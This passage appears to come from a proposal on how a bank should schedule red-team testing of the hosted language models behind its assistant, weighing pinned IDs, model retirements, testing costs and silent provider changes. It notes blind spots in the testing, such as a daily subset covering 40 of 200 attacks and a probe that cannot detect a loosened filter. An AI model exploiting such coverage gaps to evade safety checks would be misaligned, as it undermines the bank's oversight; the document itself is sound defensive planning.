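An alias carries the greatest risk of serving an untested model because its provider intends to change the model behind it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. A customer who used an alias updated that often and tested only monthly would serve an untested model for about 75 days a year. The bank can avoid most of this untested time by using a pinned ID.

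Providers eventually retire pinned models, though. Anthropic retired the Claude Opus 4.1 snapshot dated 5 August 2025 exactly a year later, and is due to retire the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot dated 29 September 2025 after 14 months. The bank should therefore expect to change models about once a year. As soon as the provider announces a retirement, the bank should run the suite on both the old model and its likely replacement, while it can still compare them.

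### Why the bank needs both a calendar and triggers

One objection to testing on a fixed calendar is that most runs will find nothing, so the bank should test only when something changes. Cost can also end a testing programme. Chauvin and colleagues mention that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The objection is strongest for a snapshot that the organisation serves itself. If every hash matches and nobody has changed the application, repeating the same attacks will mostly measure noise. The proposal therefore calls for testing the snapshot only every three months and adding new attacks each time.

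The objection is a good argument against weekly full runs for the pinned hosted model. Moving from monthly to weekly runs would add 40 runs and $24,600 a year. The bank would gain about three days of earlier warning per year at 0.27 changes a year, or about ten days at 0.86 changes, so each day would cost roughly $2,500 to $8,000. A bank whose assistant can make payments might accept that price, but one whose assistant only answers questions about fees probably wouldn't.

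The episodes support the opposite objection, that triggers miss silent changes. OpenAI announced nothing before the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not mention until 12 September, 18 days after the faulty code went live, that one of the faults also affected Claude Opus 3. A customer that waited for notices would have learned of these problems late.

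Notices can also be too vague to justify a full run. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a potential problem with three API services before the company knew how it affected users. Such a notice might mean slow answers, errors or changed behaviour. The bank can rerun the daily subset for $4 and start a full run only if the results look unusual.

The daily subset and the probe don't depend on notices, but both can miss changes. The subset contains only 40 of the 200 attacks, and the probe can't detect a loosened filter. The monthly run covers the other 160 attacks. If it reveals a regression that raised no alarm during the month, the testers should add some of the affected attacks to the daily subset.
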